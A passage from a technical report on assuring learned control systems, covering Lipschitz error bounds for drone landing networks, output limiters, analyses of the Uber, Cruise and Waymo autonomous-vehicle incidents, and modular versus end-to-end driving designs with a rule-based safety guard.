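so the height error settles within E/k. If k is 5 per second and E is 0.25 metres per second, that is 5 centimetres. The engineer needs only the number E and no account of how the network arrives at its output.

Measuring the network's error at a set of data points does not give E, because the error may be larger between them. A Lipschitz constant limits how much larger. It is the greatest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in input that causes it. Over a distance d, the network's output can change by at most L_net × d and the true missing effect by at most L_true × d. In the worst case they move in opposite directions, so

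error at a new point ≤ error at the nearest data point + (L_true + L_net) × distance

With an error of 0.05 at the nearest data point, constants of 1 and a distance of 0.1, the bound is

0.05 + (1 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.25

This is the E in the drone example. If the error were 0.05 everywhere, the same controller would hold the drone within 1 centimetre.

Developers can enforce L_net during training. A ReLU network alternates matrices with ReLUs. A matrix W stretches a vector by at most its spectral norm, σ(W), and a ReLU never stretches one. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the product of the spectral norms. For example, three matrices with norms of 2, 3 and 1.5 give a limit of 9. Spectral normalisation rescales each matrix during training so that the product stays at a chosen value, such as 1. The limit may be well above the true constant, but it holds for every input and computing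 it requires no search through cases, which avoids the main difficulty of formal verification. However, limiting how fast the output can change does not ensure that the output is correct.

### Neural Lander

Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, used this approach to land a 1.47-kilogram drone. An expert pilot flew it for about 350 seconds, first at heights between 5 centimetres and 1.5 metres and then in random motions. For each moment, the researchers calculated the missing force as mass times acceleration, minus gravity and rotor thrust. They trained a network with four hidden layers to predict the three components of this force from height, velocity, attitude and motor commands. In flight, the controller subtracts the predicted force from the thrust it would otherwise request.

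The prediction depends on the motor commands, which the controller is still working out. It therefore inserts the previous command, calculates a new one and repeats. The calculation converges only if the network responds weakly enough to the commands, which spectral normalisation can ensure. For single-number gains, their theorem says that the position error settles within

ε / [λ(K − Lρ)]

where ε is the largest error in the predicted force, λ and K are controller gains, L is the network's Lipschitz constant, and ρ limits how fast the commands change. This is E/k again, except that a more sensitive network weakens the feedback.

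The network reduced the height error on landing from 13 centimetres to zero and sideways drift by as much as 90%. In a second task, the drone flew an ellipse that passed close over a table. A new network, trained on flights near that table, cut the height error from 15.3 to 2.7 centimetres. A linear correction was not enough to land the drone. Without spectral normalisation, the network could produce unexpected commands that led to a crash, although Shi and colleagues do not say how often.

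The theorem assumes a bound ε on the network's error and derives from it a bound on the drone's position. Shi and colleagues justify ε only by the general observation that networks do well on new data that resemble their training data.

### Hardware tests since 2025

Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-ESO*, repeated the landing test on another drone and added a model-based correction. An extended state observer compares the measured motion with the predicted motion and attributes the difference to an unknown force. It can react only once the drone has begun to deviate, whereas a network can anticipate the force. In the combined design, the network makes the first estimate and the observer corrects what remains. The table gives height errors in centimetres, averaged over five landings or five laps:

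| Test | Plain controller | With network | With observer | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing as in training | 10.95 | 2.49 | 1.84 | 0.37 |
| Landing beside a slope | not reported | 3.74 | 0.66 | 1.53 |
| Fast figure of eight near the ground | 4.08 | 5.47 | 1.91 | 4.09 |

The "with network" column shows results for the Neural Lander method. Under the training conditions, it removed most of the error. In fast flight, which the training landings did not cover, the error was larger with the network than without it. Zhang and colleagues write that their combined design still outperformed the plain controller there, but 4.09 against 4.08 is no improvement. After retraining on 30 seconds of the same fast flight, the error fell to 0.89 centimetres. Another published design, in which a network replaces the observer, lost stability and could not finish the course. With only five trials and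 wide variation in some results (the 1.53 beside the slope has a standard deviation of 2.07), the smaller differences may be due to chance.

They also varied the limit on the network's Lipschitz constant in the combined design:

| Limit | Landing as in training | Landing beside a slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.73 cm | 1.69 cm |
| 0.5 | 0.71 cm | 0.63 cm |
| 1.0 | 0.37 cm | 1.53 cm |
| 2.0 | 1.43 cm | 2.59 cm |

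A very low limit keeps the network from fitting the ground effect, while a high one makes it oversensitive to noise. The best limit is lower beside the slope, so a developer who tunes it only on familiar landings will probably set it too high for unfamiliar ones.

The stability proof for this design requires that neither the true force nor the network's output change too quickly. The network does not have to be accurate, because the observer corrects its errors. Spectral normalisation and a limit on how fast the commands change together keep the network's output from changing too quickly. The limit on how fast the true force changes is an assumption, and the proven error bound may be much wider than the errors in the table.

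Two other recent controllers have also flown on real aircraft. Pries and Ryll (2025), in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, trained a partly neural controller in simulation and flew it on real drones without further tuning. *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (2026) uses physics to restrict the form of the learned correction. On the same hardware, its controller tracked as well as one with an unrestricted correction and used a twentieth of the computation.

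### The constant that nobody measures

Spectral normalisation limits L_net but not L_true, which is a property of the physical system. A steep change between two measurements does not appear in the data. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) makes the general point that samples that do not cover every input can give a lower bound on a Lipschitz constant but not an upper bound. The edge of the table in the Neural Lander tests produces a steep change, because the ground effect disappears within a short distance there. If L_true were 20 at the edge instead of 1, the bound in the worked example would rise from 0.25 to 2.15.

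Many papers assume the constant is known, including *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) and *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025). Both mention that it can be estimated from data, but a guarantee built on an estimate is no longer deterministic.

In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) use statistics to estimate the Lipschitz constant of the error directly. This constant is at most L_true + L_net and often smaller. They record the steepest slope in each of many batches of sampled pairs, fit a distribution with an upper limit to those slopes, and add a margin to that limit. Their method needs three such constants. With 97.5% confidence in each, the whole guarantee holds with a probability of about 93%, though strictly only as the batches become infinitely large.

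The planner then keeps the vehicle close to the training data, where the bound is small. In 100 simulated drone flights, the largest tracking error was about 0.01 (in a measure that combines position and angle), well below the guaranteed maximum of 0.134. An ordinary planner that ignored the bound left the region covered by the data, and its error reached 153. This is good evidence for restricting a vehicle to states near its training data, even if the guarantee is only approximate.

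Newer methods replace the constant with other assumptions about the error. *Neural Barriers* (2026) assumes that the error stays below a limit with a stated probability, and designs the control barrier function to handle the worst error within that limit. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, adjust the limit during flight. They guarantee how often the limit holds in the long run, but not that it holds during a particular landing, and they tested the method only in simulation. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) estimates the constants for its bound in simulation and applies them to a real robot arm, but nobody measured the true residual on that arm. The bound may therefore not hold on the real arm if the simulator doesn't match it closely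 enough.

A wrong assumption about the form of the missing effect can also make an error estimate too small. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, using a wavy terrain profile with a gap in the measurements. A model that assumed the right kind of wave predicted the terrain in the gap correctly, while one that assumed the wrong kind made wrong predictions and underestimated their error.

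### Why images are different

The bound is useful only if every state the vehicle visits is near a data point, and the number of points needed grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose each input ranges from 0 to 1 and every state must be within 0.1 of a data point. A simple grid needs 64 points for two inputs, about 4.8 million for six, and about 10¹⁵ for Neural Lander's twelve. Neural Lander's training flight would have supplied only 35,000 points, even at 100 measurements a second. A landing drone visits a small part of that space, so it needs far fewer points than the grid, but the developer has to show that it stays in that part. Knuth and colleagues used 9,000 training points for a system with two state variables and 9 million for a drone with six.

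A camera image contains many thousands of input values, so no data set could cover all the possibilities. The distance between two images is also a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. A distant pedestrian may occupy only a few pixels, so adding her to a photo can change it less than a passing cloud does, yet it changes the correct answer. L_true for pedestrian detection is therefore very large, and the bound is useless.

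A network inside a physics model can still use camera images. *MAGIC-VFM* (2024) passes them through a large pretrained vision network and uses the result to predict how the terrain will disturb a ground vehicle. Its stability proof allows for model errors. The images are not used to detect obstacles, so a misread image produces a wrong force estimate, which feedback can partly correct.

### Limiting the network's influence

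The simplest way to bound a network's effect is to cap its output at a fixed limit. NASA did this on a modified F-15 fighter in which a neural network adapted the flight controls. According to slides by NASA's John T. Bosworth, the network ran on a separate processor with software of a lower safety class, while the control laws ran on a four-channel system of the highest class. A limiter restricted the signals passing between the two.

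Suppose the missing effect in the drone example never exceeds 0.3 metres per second, and a limiter keeps the network's correction within the same range. At worst, the correction is 0.3 in the wrong direction and the total error is 0.6 metres per second. With k at 5, the drone stays within 12 centimetres of its target height whatever the network outputs, so the network's opacity matters less here. An assessor has to check the 0.3 bound on the missing effect, the feedback and a few lines of limiter code, all of which conventional methods can handle.

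However, the same drone would be guaranteed to stay within 6 centimetres without the network, so adding the network doubles the error bound, even if it greatly reduces the usual error. The network can also increase the actual error, as it did in the fast flights by Zhang and colleagues. A tighter limit on the network's output reduces the error it can add, but also reduces how much of the ground effect it can cancel. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) makes a similar trade-off for robot arms by letting a learned policy add only bounded torques to a conventional controller.

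The method works only if the vehicle can tolerate the worst permitted output. For the tyre-friction network described earlier, a limiter that allowed values from 0.1 to 0.9 would still permit estimated stopping distances between 5.7 and 51 metres at 10 metres per second. A pedestrian detector has no useful limit, because leaving one person off the object list can be enough to make the car hit that person.

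## What went wrong in accidents involving mixed systems?

In the two best-documented pedestrian accidents involving mixed systems, the car detected the pedestrian before hitting her, and much of the harm came from what the rest of the software did after that detection.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at 44 mph (20 metres per second) when its radar first detected her:

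| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
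| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Two rules turned these changing labels into wrong predictions. Whenever an object's label changed, the path predictor stopped using the object's earlier positions. It could not determine a direction of motion from the single position left, so it usually treated the object as stationary. When a label lasted longer, the predictor gave the object a goal typical of its kind, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. The sensors tracked the woman the whole time, but the predictor did not use their earlier measurements, even though at an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second she would have moved more than 4 metres across the road between the first detection and the "bicycle" label.

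The NTSB did not state which functions used neural networks. The classifier probably used one, while the handling of past positions and goals looks like hand-written logic. The missing "pedestrian" label may not have been purely a network error, because the NTSB attributed it to a design that did not account for jaywalkers.

A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have been early enough for the car to stop. The design limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Within both limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres, and based on the published speeds, it was about 48 metres from the point of impact.

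Instead, the system planned to steer around her, but 1.2 seconds before impact this was no longer possible. Stopping now required harder braking than the limits allowed, which triggered "action suppression". For one second, the system did not brake while it checked that the hazard was real or waited for the human operator to act. Uber had added this delay because it feared violent braking for false alarms. The operator received no alert when the delay began. After the second had passed, the car could not avoid a collision within the limits, and in that case the system was designed to sound a warning and slow down gently. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Braking at the full 7 metres per second squared from the start of the suppression would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. If the braking had built up at the permitted rate, the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph.

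The car had a second channel, Volvo's factory emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it while its own system drove because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the true benefit may have been smaller, but the NTSB agreed that deactivating the system had removed a layer of protection.

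That left the operator as the only fallback. She had been looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked down again six seconds before impact, for five seconds. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. In terms of the Simplex architecture, the design handed control to a fallback without anyone checking that it was ready, and by then the car was in a state where even a ready fallback could barely have helped.

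The neural network's opacity barely hindered the diagnosis. The NTSB's timeline does not explain why the classifier switched between "vehicle" and "other", but the logs showed which label went into the predictor and which path came out, and that was enough to identify the problem. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and anyone looking for unstable labels in those logs could probably have found them before the crash without understanding the network. After the crash, Uber made the predictor keep an object's history when its label changes, and allowed maximum braking even when it can only soften a collision. Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019), though this is the company's own claim about an accident it had already studied.

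### San Francisco, October 2023

The Cruise accident started with a human driver. General Motors' robotaxi company had hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to analyse it, and press reports of Exponent's review give this sequence:

1. On 2 October 2023, a car in the lane next to the robotaxi, about one car length ahead, struck a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) notes that the robotaxi had detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car correctly.
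2. The robotaxi slowed slightly and hit her at 18.6 mph, a speed given by Smart Cities Dive.
3. She fell out of the lidar's view. A left wheel ran over her before the car came to a halt, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.
4. The software classified the impact as a side collision, although it was frontal. It therefore chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.
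5. The software also had the car's own position wrong and did not register that the car was already in the lane beside the kerb. The car moved off at up to 7.7 mph and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres).

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the first impact, so the automated system failed mainly in steps 4 and 5. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor knock from the side, and the manoeuvre seems to have worked as intended. It was dangerous because its inputs were wrong. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors: the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her, and the car's location.

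The system also failed to recognize the woman after the impact, although a wide-angle camera showed her feet and lower legs until the final stop. It detected them briefly but, as Fox Business reports, did not classify or track her. The neural network was probably at fault, since a detector trained on whole pedestrians could easily fail to recognize a pair of legs beside a wheel. But the car had tracked her until moments earlier, and a person who disappears at the instant of a collision is most likely under or beside the car. A written rule to keep the car still in that situation would have prevented the dragging, even without better recognition of legs.

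Investigators had little trouble reconstructing what the machine did. Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation recovered nearly every detail, and that the main point it could not settle was what Cruise's remote staff had seen that evening. Outsiders had less information. Koopman (2024) based his analysis of the accident on a 109-page report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted 86-page technical review. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those at General Motors. These gaps come from secrecy, and a fully interpretable network would not have closed them. Secrecy is also why nobody outside the company can tell whether a network or a written rule misjudged the type of collision.

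### Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

No Waymo accident has a public account as detailed as these two. The best sources are Waymo's recall filings, in which the company describes a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The recall itself is usually a wireless software update, which Waymo has often finished before filing.

| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy | Known result |
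|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hitting gates and chains | 1,212 | Software, by December 2024 | No repeat in the later recalls |
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software, by 17 November 2025 | Violations continued |
| May 2026 | Driving into standing water on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on operation; final remedy in development when filed | Not known |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software, by 29 June 2026 | Cars entered closed lanes again |
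| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving; final remedy in development | Too early |
| November 2026 | Moving off after an officer's stop signal | 4,488 | Software, by 6 November 2026 | Too early |

The collisions with gates and chains are the clearest perception failure in the list. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes software that sometimes failed to detect thin or semi-stationary objects, causing at least seven low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024, none with injuries. A chain across a driveway returns few lidar points and probably appears in few training images. There is no public information on whether the detector, the tracker or a filter dropped these objects, so opacity may have contributed, but this can't be checked.

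### An old rule and a new predictor

The clearest account of an interface failure comes from Waymo's school-bus recall. Waymo's cars had long used a feature that keeps them from blocking "priority vehicles" such as buses. In August 2025 the company released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. According to Waymo's description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes led a car waiting behind a school bus to calculate that it was blocking the bus. The old feature then made the car drive past the bus while the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out.

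The feature had not changed, and the new predictor may well have been better on average. The fault arose because an unwritten assumption about the predictor's output no longer held. A contract between the two components would have stated that assumption. The remedy made waiting for a school bus take priority over keeping out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

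Its engineers found the cause within weeks of the first known event on 22 September, so opacity did not delay the diagnosis for long. Opacity may have mattered before the release. If the predictor was a network, which the filing does not specify, nobody could have told from inspecting it when its output would differ from the old predictor's. Replaying recorded encounters with school buses would probably still have revealed the problem.

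The update did not end the violations. According to a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, cited by The Robot Report, five incidents came after Waymo had given assurances about a fix. Another, on 12 January 2026, resulted from a failure in the human fallback rather than the problem the recall had repaired. The car stopped and queried a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. According to the NTSB, the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Six vehicles passed the bus during that stop, and at least two of the others were ordinary passenger cars.

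In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, and NHTSA's stated reason is that most of the reported incidents happened after the remedy date. This shows that the remedy was incomplete, but not that it had no effect. The cars had driven with the fault for about two months before the fix, and almost a year had passed since. Even if the update had cut the monthly rate by two thirds, most incidents would probably still fall in the longer period. Human drivers don't set a good standard either. School Bus Fleet reports thousands of violations in Austin in one school year, the vast majority by people. Nobody has published how many buses Waymo's cars met, so the rates can't be compared.

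### Closed freeways

In 2026, Waymo's cars continued to make errors in freeway construction zones after two rounds of fixes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April, in which cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced what it called operational mitigations. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and resumed service on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, followed by three on 9 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. The company reported no collisions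 or injuries from the autumn events.

Waymo's filing gives two causes for the spring events, joined by "and/or": the cars put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or they did not recognise the construction zone. In the first case, the car registers the cones but a planning rule or learned policy ranks them too low. In the second, perception fails. Waymo ought to be able to tell the two apart from its logs, which would show whether the zone was in the car's world model. The "and/or" may mean that the cause varied between events, but an outside assessor cannot tell from it which part failed on 18 May. The seven cars also illustrate a common-cause failure across a fleet, because cars running the same software can all make the same mistake on one day, which seven human drivers would be very unlikely to do.

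In the flooding recall, it is also unclear whether perception or a later decision failed. NHTSA (2026) describes cars that may slow down and then drive into standing water. The slowing suggests that the perception system detected something and that a later decision was wrong, but a partial or uncertain detection would produce the same behaviour.

### Lost from view

A collision on 8 May 2026 led to Waymo's recall over officers' signals. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the filing on the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies, reports that the car stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms the outline.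 The car had evidently recognised the signal, so the likely fault is that it stopped following the instruction once it could no longer see the officer.

Uber's system in Tempe, Cruise's in San Francisco and Waymo's all failed to keep using information they already had. Uber's predictor discarded a pedestrian's past positions, Cruise's system lost a woman it had been tracking moments before, and Waymo's car stopped acting on a signal it had obeyed. Tests of a detector on single images would not reveal these faults, however many images the tests included. But engineers can write and inspect a rule for how long a system should keep responding to a stop signal or to a pedestrian it no longer detects.

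Federal agencies are also investigating a collision in January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, and caused minor injuries. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, as summarised by Santa Monica Daily Press, the girl ran out between two stationary vehicles, and the car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked and hit her. There may have been no malfunction, but NHTSA is examining whether the car drove cautiously enough so close to a school at drop-off time, which is a question about the speed its designers intended.

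### Do networks fail more often than everything else?

If opacity were the main source of danger in mixed systems, the errors in these cases should cluster in the learned components. A rival hypothesis is that hand-written logic and the interfaces between components fail as often as networks do. Leaving out Santa Monica, where no fault has been established, the cases divide as follows:

| Case | Did recognition fail? | Did later logic or an interface fail? |
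|---|---|---|
| Uber | Yes | Yes |
| Cruise | Yes, after the impact | Yes |
| Gates and chains | Yes | Not reported |
| School buses (original fault) | Not reported | Yes |
| Standing water | Unclear | Probably |
| Construction zones | Yes, in Phoenix | Probably |
| Officer's signal | Apparently not | Probably |

Recognition failed in four of the seven cases. Later logic or an interface failed in at least three of them and probably in six. These cases fit the rival hypothesis well. They are also evidence against the idea that a perfect perception network would have prevented every failure, because the school-bus fault did not require a perception error.

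These cases support little more than that. Even if they were a random sample, six out of seven would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 42% to nearly 100%, and five of them come from one company. The table also sorts faults by function, but the hypothesis is about technique. Recognition is nearly always learned, but prediction and planning may be learned or hand-written, and only the NTSB's report on Uber describes the logic in enough detail to identify explicit rules. Comparing how often the two kinds of component fail would also require knowing how often each had the chance to fail, and no developer publishes that.

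The selection is probably also biased, in both directions. Investigators focus on serious injuries, and a serious accident usually takes several failures at once, because trackers and monitors compensate for most single errors of a network. Counting accidents therefore makes the surrounding logic look worse than counting errors would. Recalls are biased too, because a company needs a fault that it can describe and repair before it can file one, such as "the old feature misread the new predictions". A detector that misses one oddly dressed pedestrian for reasons nobody can identify may lead only to another training image. Failures due to opacity are thus the least likely to appear in the public record. In both the school-bus and the construction-zone filings, Waymo left the cause field blank and put what explanation it gave under the description of the defect.

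In the published accounts, opacity is not listed as a cause of any accident, and it did not stop investigators from working out what the car had done. Investigators could do this largely because these systems record what passes between their components. The NTSB, for example, could read the label "bicycle" in a log without knowing how the classifier had arrived at it.

The opacity of neural networks is a greater problem when a developer has to show that a repair will last. Uber could inspect the rule that discarded past positions, change it, and know that the new version keeps them for every object. A developer who retrains a network to recognise construction zones cannot be as sure that it will recognise the next arrangement of cones, and has to test it. Waymo's June 2026 update was meant to improve both recognition and priorities. The autumn incidents showed that the update had not been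 enough, but they did not show whether recognition or priorities had failed again.

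## Is a modular system easier to assure than a single end-to-end network?

Investigators could reconstruct the accidents in Tempe and San Francisco because the cars recorded what one component passed to the next. A single network that turns camera images into a driving path may leave no such record, because it produces no label such as "bicycle" unless its developers add one. Several companies have moved towards single networks, even though these records seem a good reason to build cars from modules. Designs called "end-to-end" also differ a good deal in what an assessor can check.

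### Separate modules, joint training and single networks

In a modular system, developers write or train each part separately, and the parts exchange quantities that people can read. Autoware's default setup works this way. Its detector learned to match labelled objects, and the planner's driving performance did not affect that training.

Developers train modules jointly by comparing the final path with a good example and passing the error back through the planner into the perception network. The perception network therefore learns to supply whatever information helps the planner. It passes much of this information as embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training rather than from anyone's definition. Developers also train the system to produce readable intermediate results, such as an object list.

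A single network goes from sensor data to a path or to steering and braking commands with no required result in between.

People use "end-to-end" for both of the last two designs. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov has pointed out that the phrase describes a training method, not an architecture, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The confusion is common. @IT (2026), a Japanese technology site, reported in June that Waymo did not use an end-to-end approach, although six months earlier Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) had described training in which error signals run through the whole model.

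### What the companies have disclosed

The Tesla and Wayve entries in this table are based on executives' remarks and a Wayve diagram, both reported by Understanding AI. The Mobileye entry is based on the company's older argument for two redundant perception systems.

| Company | Design, by its own account | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Jointly trained modules with readable object lists, and a validation layer that checks every path | Whether the validation layer has its own perception |
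| Tesla | A single network, which replaced hand-written code | Whether any separate checks surround it |
| Wayve | A single network, with a "safety expert sub-system" | What the sub-system does |
| NVIDIA | An end-to-end driving model beside a classical system, with an arbiter | Which data the arbiter relies on |
| Mobileye | One camera channel and one radar and lidar channel, with RSS | How much of each channel Mobileye trains as one network |

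The differences may be smaller than they appear in the table. Understanding AI suggests that Tesla and Wayve probably play down the modular parts of their systems because investors like the idea of one large model. It also argues that Waymo's model would look much like theirs without its sensor fusion encoder, the module that combines camera, lidar and radar data to locate objects quickly and precisely.

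Waymo has the opposite incentive. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. The interview gives no figures for this, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour its own head start. Waymo's low crash rate doesn't show how much the architecture contributed, because it reflects the whole system.

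### What a readable interface allows

In a modular system, engineers who know which objects are in a scene can check whether the object list contains them. If a single network drives too close to a pedestrian, the car's path alone does not show whether the network failed to detect her or wrongly predicted where she would go. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, acknowledged this advantage when he said that Tesla used to work with explicit modules because they were "so much easier to debug". Monitors also need readable quantities, such as the distance used to check a stopping-distance rule.

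Contracts also require that the planner receive nothing from perception except the object list. The proof for the braking van relies on this condition, which joint training removes. In Waymo's design, the module that generates the path receives embeddings as well as objects. The path may depend on the embeddings even when every object on the list is correct, so bounding the list's errors does not bound the path. Driving models whose stated reasons do not determine their actions have a similar problem. Engineers can still use a readable list to find faults, and a validation layer can check against it, but the safety argument then depends mostly on that layer.

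Joint training also makes test results go out of date sooner. A developer who retrains a separate detector can keep the evidence about the planner's code if the assumptions between the two still hold. In Waymo's school-bus recall, they did not. When developers retrain all the modules together, any of them may change, so earlier tests of each one become much less useful.

### What the interface costs

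Designers have to decide in advance what an object list contains, and any information that does not fit is lost. A typical entry gives an object's type, position, size and speed. It leaves out that a man at the kerb is looking over his shoulder at the traffic, which a human driver would use to guess whether he is about to cross. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. In a research system that Waymo described in 2024, training determined what the system recorded about each object, which might include the position of a pedestrian's head and limbs.

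Hand-made categories can also cause harm. In Tempe, the system discarded an object's past positions whenever its label changed, which was possible only because the design used labels. A jointly trained system could have used the woman's movement without first classifying her, although it might have failed in some other way. Errors also grow along a chain of modules if each module uses the previous one's best estimate without accounting for its uncertainty. For example, an overestimate of the van's speed moves the planned stopping point.

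Elluswamy gave up modules because he found human values very hard to write as code. For example, a programmer would have to set a numerical limit on how far a car may move towards oncoming traffic to give a cyclist more room. According to @IT, Elon Musk said in 2023 that Tesla had replaced 300,000 lines of C++ with a network trained on millions of video clips. Even Waymo no longer uses many small modules. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the old arrangement "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale.

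Separate tests are less useful if a module's score is a poor guide to how the car drives. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence on this from Fail2Drive, a benchmark of rare hazards in the CARLA simulator. Two of the entries read the true state of the scene from the simulator, so their perception is effectively perfect. On unfamiliar scenes, one of them, the learned planner PlanT 2.0, completed 58.0% of routes cleanly. The other, a rule-based planner, completed 95.3%, though its name suggests it was adapted to this benchmark. TransFuser v6, an end-to-end network that had to work from sensor data, completed 70.7%. Perfect perception therefore did not ensure good driving, since PlanT 2.0 did worse than a network with imperfect perception.

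The racing drone that flew safely despite frequent breaches of its perception contract supports the same conclusion. These comparisons are indirect, since none of them measures how driving changes as a detector is improved in steps. They still suggest that a detection score means little until someone has worked out which errors the planner can tolerate.

### Five rules around a frozen network

A developer can also keep the end-to-end network and constrain it with written rules. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues did this with TransFuser v6, a later version of the network used in the Synergistic Simplex tests. They left its weights unchanged and added a guard between it and the vehicle's controls.

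The guard treats each command as two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for throttle or brake, where 1 is full throttle and −1 full braking. Five rules set limits on these numbers:

- The car must not run into an obstacle on its planned path.
- It must keep to the urban speed limit.
- It must stop at red lights.
- It must give way to pedestrians in or about to enter its path.
- It must not steer so sharply for its speed that it loses grip.

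The guard then executes the permitted command closest to the network's. Each rule limits only one of the two numbers, so the guard sets any number that exceeds its limit to that limit. If the network outputs a throttle of 0.6 and the strictest rule allows at most −0.3, the car brakes at 0.3 and the network's steering command stays unchanged.

Most of the rules calculate the highest speed from which the car could still stop within the distance d to the hazard, then compare it with the current speed v:

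limit = (√(2ad) − v) / c

where a is an assumed braking rate and c a constant that scales the result. Suppose a is 6 metres per second squared, c is 5 metres per second, and a car travelling at 10 metres per second has 6 metres left before a red light. The highest safe speed is then 8.5 metres per second, and the limit is −0.3.

This example also shows that the rule can brake too weakly. The car needs 8.3 metres to stop, so it is already too late, yet the rule requires less than a third of full braking. At exactly 8.3 metres the limit is 0, which lets the car coast when it has to start braking at the assumed rate. A low value for a or a generous margin in d can compensate, and the obstacle rule has an extra emergency limit at close range. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues call the corrections safe by construction, but they do not prove that these margins are large enough, so the guard has no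 equivalent of the Simplex theorem.

Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair present the same hazard on the same road, one with familiar objects and one with unfamiliar ones. Three runs of each unfamiliar route gave these results:

| Measure | Network alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score (progress, reduced for each infraction) | 79.5 | 80.0 |
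| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with driving below the minimum speed | 72.3% | 92.0% |

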